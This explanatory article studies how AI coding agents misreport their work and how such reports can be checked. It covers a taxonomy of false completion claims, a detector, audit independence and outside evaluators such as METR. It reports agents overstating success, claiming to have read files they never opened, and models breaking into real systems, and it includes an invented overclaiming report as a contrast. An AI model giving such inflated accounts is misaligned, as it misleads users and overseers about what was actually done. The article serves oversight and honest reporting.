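| A required part was missing | 110 | "All changes are in place", but the page still used its old text boxes |
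| The promised behaviour failed under some condition | 71 | The agent raised a default limit to 20,000 results, but the search page set its own limit of 100 |
| A first step served as proof of the final result | 56 | The agent added code to create database tables, but the code discarded every instruction |
| An unproven cause became a fact | 25 | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
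| The outcome of a check was wrong | 21 | "All clean", from a line that showed only that the check had run |
| A technical rule was wrong | 17 | A tool supposedly printed no closing message in trial runs, but it did |
| An action was misdescribed | 13 | The agent reported adding a help text in seven places and had missed one |
| The work belonged to another object | 13 | The agent changed a settings page and reported a change to a different display |
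| The work belonged to another version | 12 | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check on the previous version |
| A number was wrong | 11 | The agent reported 14 open tasks when there were 10 |
| The source was wrong | 3 | The agent traced a piece of code to the wrong component |

The first three types make up the category of overstated success, which accounts for 69.3 per cent of the claims. Its share of all false claims may differ, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation.

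Many of these reports were largely true. In one case, a user wanted changes added to a *pull request*, a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent combined the changes, and the resulting code passed 225 tests. The agent then uploaded the code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request drew on. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The log showed a successful upload, so a checker who looked only for an error message would have approved the report.

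In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated version of its host program, and the agent assured the user that it "should start normally". The plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead have reported the 19-millisecond start, said that the host program was simulated, and added that startup in the real one "remains to be checked".

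Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes; a few long cases raised the averages.

The sample comes from developers who chose to make their sessions public, and it contains no private company code. The SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote nearly all the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues labelled. The 37 per cent figure therefore applies mainly to one family of models, several versions ago, and may not hold for other agents.

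### A program that checks the claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the record and gives its reasons with excerpts. Its instructions are based on the eleven types, so it looks for problems such as a test that covered less than the report implies. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

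| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

For every 100 false claims, FaithDetector would catch about 87, miss 13 and wrongly flag about 9 true claims. It wrongly flagged about 2.2 per cent of the true claims, and the reports had nearly six assessed claims each on average. If errors were independent, about one in eight entirely accurate reports with six claims would get at least one false alarm.

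In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's report that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The file was absent before the installation, the installation succeeded, and creating that file is a normal side effect. A strict auditor might also flag the report, but an agent that had to confirm every routine effect would spend much of its time doing so.

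The scores come from 2,356 claims that the researchers had already listed and judged. A false claim that they overlooked can't count as a miss, so the recall figure may be too high. Nobody has yet tested whether users who see the alarms make better decisions.

Another risk is that agents trained to satisfy such a detector could learn which false claims it misses, or learn to claim almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same marks for the work, but only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting.

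### How independent is the checker?

An audit firm can't have the team that did the work approve its own file. It is less clear whether one agent's check of another is independent, because both may run on the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the checker, how much technology it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

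Suppose a company's internal audit department uses a second agent, built on the same model, to check the first agent against the provider's logs. The department belongs to the same organisation (1), the agents share a model (0), and the provider or the company could have altered the logs (1). The overall grade is 0, the same as for an agent that vouches for itself.

Shared technology matters because copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Let s be the share of errors that every copy misses because of a common blind spot, and q the chance that a copy independently misses any other error. The share of errors that all k copies miss is then s + (1 − s)q^k. With s at 5 per cent and q at 10 per cent, one copy misses 14.5 per cent of errors, two together miss about 6 per cent, and three about 5.1 per cent. Adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent, but a checker without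 the blind spot could.

Models from different companies also share some blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. They therefore reserve the top grade for checks that combine different vendors' models or use an ordinary program that anyone can rerun, such as one that matches invoices with orders.

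The protocol is a model and has not been tried on a real agent. Its weakest-link rule is also crude. Under the paper's assumed values, the internal audit department would catch 5.9 per cent of two kinds of error that the first agent had missed. That is poor but better than catching none, and the grade of 0 hides the difference. The separate grades are more useful than the overall one because they show the operator what to change. In the SWE-chat study, for example, a model from OpenAI checked reports written mostly by models from Anthropic, which is better than having a model check itself.

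### Outside evaluators who disclose what they could not show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has to report on companies that control much of the evidence. It is a rare public example of a checker that discloses its own scope limitations.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. None had the right to approve the final report, but each could redact its confidential information, and each could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective decision. It also disclosed that it needs good relations with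 the companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. In a statement at the top, the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. Readers need to know both what the company was allowed to do and what it did, because the right of veto may have made the reviewers more cautious even though Anthropic didn't use it.

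Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The first results came out in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions on risk, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So the November reviewers had seen far more than the October ones, but the public could check less of their reasoning. Neither arrangement is clearly better for the reader, who has to trust either Anthropic's account or METR's reading of secret evidence.

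METR also words its conclusions differently from financial auditors. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

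This form of conclusion covers both whether the claim is right and whether the report supports it. Someone checking an agent's report can use it too, by writing, "I tested the repair on the live server, and it works. The agent's report doesn't establish this, because the agent tested it only on a copy." The user learns that they can rely on the repair and that the agent needs better instructions.

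Preparing records for an outsider can reveal what an earlier search missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while assembling records for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

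### What a checker needs from an agent

The simplest way for an agent to make a report easier to check is to cite an entry in the run record for each important claim. If the report says "All 212 tests passed (entry 318, version 7 of the code, Linux)", a person or a program can go straight to the result and see which version the agent tested. Such references would have exposed several errors in the table of false claims, such as the health check on the previous version. References take up space, so an agent can limit them to the claims the user will act on.

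The checker also needs records that the agent can't change. Auditors close their files, and an operator can do something similar by sending each entry to storage that the agent can only add to. The operator could still alter the log, however. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an operator's or provider's log as a 1. For a 2, the entries must be signed and an outside party must hold a copy of their digital fingerprint, so that later changes can be detected.

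Even an unaltered record can mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that fingerprinted web files but could read only the first 8,388,608 bytes of each. The fingerprint of a longer file was genuine but covered only the beginning. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the agent or tool left out and why. An entry like "Read contracts.pdf, pages 1–40 of 112, stopped at size limit" meets most of this requirement.

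The third requirement is a record kept by somebody else, because an agent's own log can't establish that nothing is missing from it, as Zhao proved. For the misdirected upload, that record was the pull request page, where the user saw that the conflicts remained. For a payment it would be the bank's statement, and for an email the mail server's log. A good report names the outside record that would settle each main claim, even if the agent couldn't open it.

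Required fields help only if somebody reads what is in them. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested a format for recording decisions, such as why an image was cleared for release. The automatic check caught every deleted field in a set of invented records, but it accepted a record with empty fields for the claim, rule, scope and limits. A program can easily reject empty fields, but it has more trouble detecting an entry like "limitations: some data may be incomplete", which fills the field and gives the user nothing to act on.

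### What the log does not contain

Brandes also points out that a false record can pass every check of its form. If a tool logs "backup completed" when the disk was full, the agent's report will match the log, and both will be wrong. Only evidence from outside the log, such as an attempt to restore the backup, can reveal the error.

A log can show that a text reached the model, but not that the model took it into account. An agent that loads a whole contract and overlooks the clause that matters can leave the same log as one that found the clause and thought it harmless. Approvals have the same weakness, since a logged click doesn't show whether the person read what they approved.

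Confessions can supply some of the missing information, but only about faults the model has detected. A checker who compared the report on argan oil with its log, for example, would have found that they agreed. The checker would have needed to know about the two databases the agent never searched to see what was wrong.

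## A worked example: an AI agent's report on supplier contracts

A company asks an AI agent which of its 60 supplier contracts, worth $12.0 million a year, will renew automatically before 31 March. The finance director wants to cancel some of them, and a contract that renews usually commits the company to another year of payments. This case is invented, like Zhao's example of the emailed documents, and nobody ran an agent, so it shows how to apply the rules but not how well agents follow them.

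### The assignment

The agent starts from the company's register, a spreadsheet that gives each contract's supplier, annual value and file name. Before opening any files, it settles four points with the finance director:

- A contract renews automatically if it continues for a further period unless someone gives notice.
- The review covers the 60 contracts in the register and renewal dates from 1 February to 30 March. Contracts that run to the end of March and renew on 1 April are outside it.
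- The signed contract and any signed amendments decide whether a contract renews. An email about the contract is weaker evidence.
- A gap matters if it could change the annual value of the renewing contracts by $0.6 million or more.

The second point is easy to overlook. Many contracts end on the last day of a quarter, so reading "before 31 March" to include 31 March could add many more.

The worksheet Zhao uses to prepare a claim for checking also has a line for what can't be learned from the records even when all of them are present. Here that would include a spoken agreement between a manager and a supplier to end a contract early. It would also include a contract that nobody entered in the register, so the agent compares the register with the company's payments and finds no regular supplier missing.

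### Files that open but contain no text

The agent reads 48 contracts and finds 9 that renew automatically before 31 March, worth $1.4 million a year. Five files are locked, and the file tool returns an error for each. Another seven are scanned images with no text to extract, so the tool reports success but returns an empty result.

The scans are more dangerous than the locked files because an agent that searches them for the word "renew" finds nothing and may count them as contracts without a renewal clause. Agents in an earlier test made a similar mistake when they took an empty search result to mean that no such people existed. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found the same failure with historical documents. Tools that extract only embedded text scored 0 per cent on documents that had none, and they gave no warning.

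A simple check catches this by treating a file with 14 pages and no characters as unread, regardless of the tool's status message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that runs checks on every tool result. If a result fails, the software repeats the call once. If the result fails again and the check is reliable enough, the software withholds the doubtful values and reports to the agent which ones it could not verify and which other tool could redo the step. The software estimates a check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good examples that have passed. If 48 files known to be readable had all passed the page check, the estimate would be 1/50, or 2 per cent.

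The 48 contracts that did return text need checking too, because a single missing page could contain the renewal clause. In *AGORA* (2026), a test of agents on workplace documents, 31,300 of 764,550 PDF pages (about 4.1 per cent) failed to convert to text. If pages failed at random at that rate, more than half of all 20-page contracts would be missing at least one page. Failures probably cluster in bad scans, but the agent can't assume that.

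A file can also contain text that is wrong. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that copies tables from clinical trial protocols. The agent must test each file before choosing how to read it, because a damaged text layer can produce neat rows full of wrong characters. In the constructed case, every page of the 48 contracts passes both checks.

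Even then, the agent can misread a clause. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step correctly, apparently because it recognised the standard argument. A model could similarly mistake an unusual renewal clause for the usual one. The agent therefore copies each contract's renewal or expiry clause into its notes word for word, with the page number, so that a second reader can check it.

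### Other ways to get the evidence

The 12 unread contracts don't yet count as a scope limitation, because the agent has not tried other routes. It should try these first:

| Problem | What to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Seven scans | Repeat the call once | A second empty result doesn't show that the pages are blank |
| | View the pages as images, or use a program that recognises printed characters | Misread dates |
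| | Look for the original word-processor file | It may be a draft that differs from the signed version |
| Five locked files | Ask the finance director and the legal department for the passwords or unlocked copies | Guessing a password would exceed the agent's permission |
| | Ask the suppliers for their copies, if the company agrees | A supplier may gain from a renewal |
| All 12 | Look at past payments | They can show that a contract continued, but not whether it renews automatically |

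The best character-recognition program in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* got more than 97 per cent of characters right on every type of document. That is accurate enough to find a renewal clause but not to rely on the date in it. If each character had a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-character date would contain an error about 26 per cent of the time. The agent, or a person, should check the date against the image of the page.

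In this case none of the routes works in time. The agent's workspace passes only text to the model and has no text-recognition program. This restriction is realistic, because the workspace in *AGORA* came with a fixed set of document tools and no network access to install more. The agent finds no other copies, the legal department doesn't answer before the finance director's deadline, and the company doesn't want the agent to contact suppliers. The agent therefore has a scope limitation covering seven scans worth $1.9 million a year and five locked files worth $1.2 million.

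Solving only one of the two problems would not be enough. Suppose someone read the seven scans and found one more renewal, worth $0.2 million. The confirmed total would rise to 10 contracts and $1.6 million, but the five locked files could still add $1.2 million, twice the amount that matters to the finance director.

### The coverage and the possible range

The agent can now calculate its coverage, and the lowest and highest answers that the evidence allows.

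| | Contracts | Annual value |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 60 | $12.0 million |
| Read | 48 (80%) | $8.9 million (about 74%) |
| Renewing, among those read | 9 (18.75%) | $1.4 million (15.7%) |
| Unread | 12 | $3.1 million |
| Lowest possible total, if no unread contract renews | 9 | $1.4 million |
| Highest possible total, if every unread contract renews | 21 | $4.5 million |

Coverage is lower by value than by count because the unread contracts are larger, averaging about $258,000 a year compared with $185,000 for those the agent read. If the agent reports only that it read 80 per cent of the contracts, its work will look more complete than it is to readers who care about how much spending it covered.

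The range holds only if the agent classified all 48 contracts correctly and the values in the register are right.

### Choosing the form of the answer

The unread contracts are worth more than five times the finance director's threshold, so the gap in the evidence is material and the agent can't answer without qualification.

The agent cannot safely avoid this conclusion by assuming that the unread contracts are like the others, because they are not a random sample. They are larger on average, and the scans may be older contracts with different standard terms. If 15.7 per cent of their value also renewed, the missing amount would be only $0.49 million, below the threshold. But IAASA also tells auditors to consider what the missing evidence could conceal, which may be much more than the most likely amount. Even if each of the 12 had the same 18.75 per cent chance of renewing, independently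 of the others, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that three or more renewed, and three of average size would be worth about $775,000.

It is harder to decide whether the gap is pervasive. The 12 unread contracts hold about a quarter of the total value and could more than triple the amount found, which is an argument for giving no conclusion. But the finance director asked which contracts renew, and the answer for one contract doesn't depend on the others, so the unread files can't change what the agent found in the 48 it read. The agent can also name all 12, so the finance director knows which contracts are in doubt. A qualified answer is better for this question, because withholding a conclusion would keep nine usable results from the company.

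A different question could require a different form. If the finance director had asked whether the renewals will cost more than $2 million a year, the agent would have to say it can't tell, because the range is $1.4 million to $4.5 million.

Now suppose that 35 files are locked instead of five, and that the seven scans are still unreadable. The agent has read only 18 contracts, worth $3.4 million, and found three renewals worth $0.5 million. The other 42 contracts are worth $8.6 million, so between 3 and 45 contracts could renew, worth between $0.5 million and $9.1 million. The agent should write, "I can't say which of the 60 supplier contracts renew before 31 March, because I could read only 18 of them." "Three contracts renew, except possibly for 42 others" would look like a qualified answer but give the reader very little information about the 60. The agent should still list the three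 renewals, because the company may soon have to give notice on them. Auditors must likewise describe known problems even in a disclaimer.

The right form for the report changes somewhere between 12 and 42 unread contracts. Stating the number of unread contracts in the first sentence helps the reader whichever form the agent chooses.

### A contract that rests on a supplier's email

One of the five locked files is a contract for office cleaning, worth $0.3 million a year. In the company's mail archive, the agent finds a message dated 20 November from the supplier's account manager, telling the purchasing office that the contract "rolls over on 1 March as usual".

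The agent first describes the source, using the factors from ODNI's list that matter here: access, motive, age and validation. It might write:

> The supplier's account manager wrote the email on 20 November, and I found nothing more recent. She did not quote the contract, and her company gains if you believe renewal is automatic. Your payments show a new price each March for three years, which would fit either automatic renewal or a new agreement each year.

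The payments don't settle the matter, so the claim depends on one unchecked source with an interest in the answer.

The agent then states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences:

> The cleaning contract will probably renew on 1 March (55 to 80 per cent, an untested estimate). I have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one email from the supplier and I have not seen the contract.

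The locked file contains the answer, so the finance director would do better to get the password than to weigh the estimated probability.

The cleaning contract stays among the 12 unread ones. If the agent counted it as a tenth renewal, the lower end of the range would depend on the supplier's claim. The range of 9 to 21 already allows for the possibility that this contract is a renewal.

### Two reports on the same work

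The first report overclaims:

> I reviewed all 60 supplier contracts. Ten, worth a total of $1.7 million a year, renew automatically before 31 March. The other 50 do not renew in this period, so you don't need to act on them. Some documents were of limited quality, and the results are subject to verification.

Real agents have exaggerated more about what they read. In one run by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 reported reading "every ticket, activity history, and linked record" in a software backlog after opening 106 of the 519 files.

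The second report opens with the answer and the exception because ODNI wants the main message first. Its paragraph on the unread files follows the order of IAASA's model report on a foreign investment: the amount, what the auditor could not check, the cause and the consequence.

> This report is qualified because I could not read 12 of your 60 supplier contracts. I read every page of the other 48, which make up about 74 per cent of the annual value. Nine of those, worth $1.4 million a year, renew automatically before 31 March. The attached list gives the renewal clause, page number and last day for notice for each of the nine, and the first deadline is 14 February. The 12 unread contracts are worth $3.1 million a year, so the full total could be anything from $1.4 million (9 contracts) to $4.5 million (21 contracts). I don't know the notice deadlines for any of the 12, and some may be soon.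 Seven of them ($1.9 million) are scans. The file tool returned no text from these, and I can't view images here. The other five ($1.2 million) are locked, and the legal department has not answered my request of 1 February for the passwords. One locked contract, for office cleaning ($0.3 million), will probably renew on 1 March (55 to 80 per cent, an untested estimate). I have low confidence in this because it depends on one email from the supplier, who gains from a renewal and did not quote the contract. Could you send me the five passwords and ask someone to read the renewal clauses in the seven scans? I need both because either group alone could add more than your limit of $0.6 million.

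The table marks the differences.

| | Overclaiming report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Claims all 60 contracts, although the run record shows text from only 48 | Gives the number unread in the heading and the first sentence |
| Number of renewals | Counts the cleaning contract as a tenth, on the strength of the email | Counts nine from the contracts themselves and reports the tenth separately |
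| The other contracts | States that 50 do not renew, although the agent read only 39 of these | Leaves all 12 unread contracts open |
| Value | Gives one figure, $1.7 million | Gives the confirmed $1.4 million and a range up to $4.5 million |
| Cause of the gap | "Limited quality", which could mean anything | Seven scans and five locked files, with the value of each group |
| Reservation | "Subject to verification", with no hint of what might be wrong | Names the possible effect: more contracts may renew |
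| Evidence | None | Clause and page number for each renewal |
| Next step | Tells the company to do nothing about 50 contracts | Gives the first deadline and asks for two specific things |

If all the unread contracts renew, a company relying on the first report will have $2.8 million a year in commitments it did not expect. The report's closing caveat would not help, because it does not identify which files the finance director should open.

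The second report is about five times as long, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph still gets the answer, the exception and the range. The rest covers most of what Yang and colleagues want from a claim that work is complete: what the claim concerns, how the agent checked it, which record supports it and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether readers make better decisions with such reports.

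An agent could also report too little, writing only that it can't identify the renewals because some files were unreadable. Its statement about the files would be true, but the company would lose nine findings and could miss the 14 February deadline.

### Handing the result on

Another agent may take over when the passwords arrive. Yang and colleagues recommend that progress records list established results with their evidence and keep pending checks separate. Here the record should give the findings on the 48 contracts, with clause and page numbers, and, separately, the seven scans and five locked files that still need checking. According to *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, a tool's limits should stay visible through to the final output, so the record should also mention that the file tool reports success when it reads a scan. Otherwise the next agent may run the same search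 and conclude that the seven scanned contracts have no renewal clause.

Some readers will see only one line, for example in an email to the board. That line has no room for the cleaning contract, but the exception covers it, because it is one of the 12:

> At least nine of the 60 supplier contracts renew automatically before 31 March, and any of the 12 unread contracts might too. The nine are worth $1.4 million a year. The 12 unread contracts (seven scans and five locked files) are worth $3.1 million a year.
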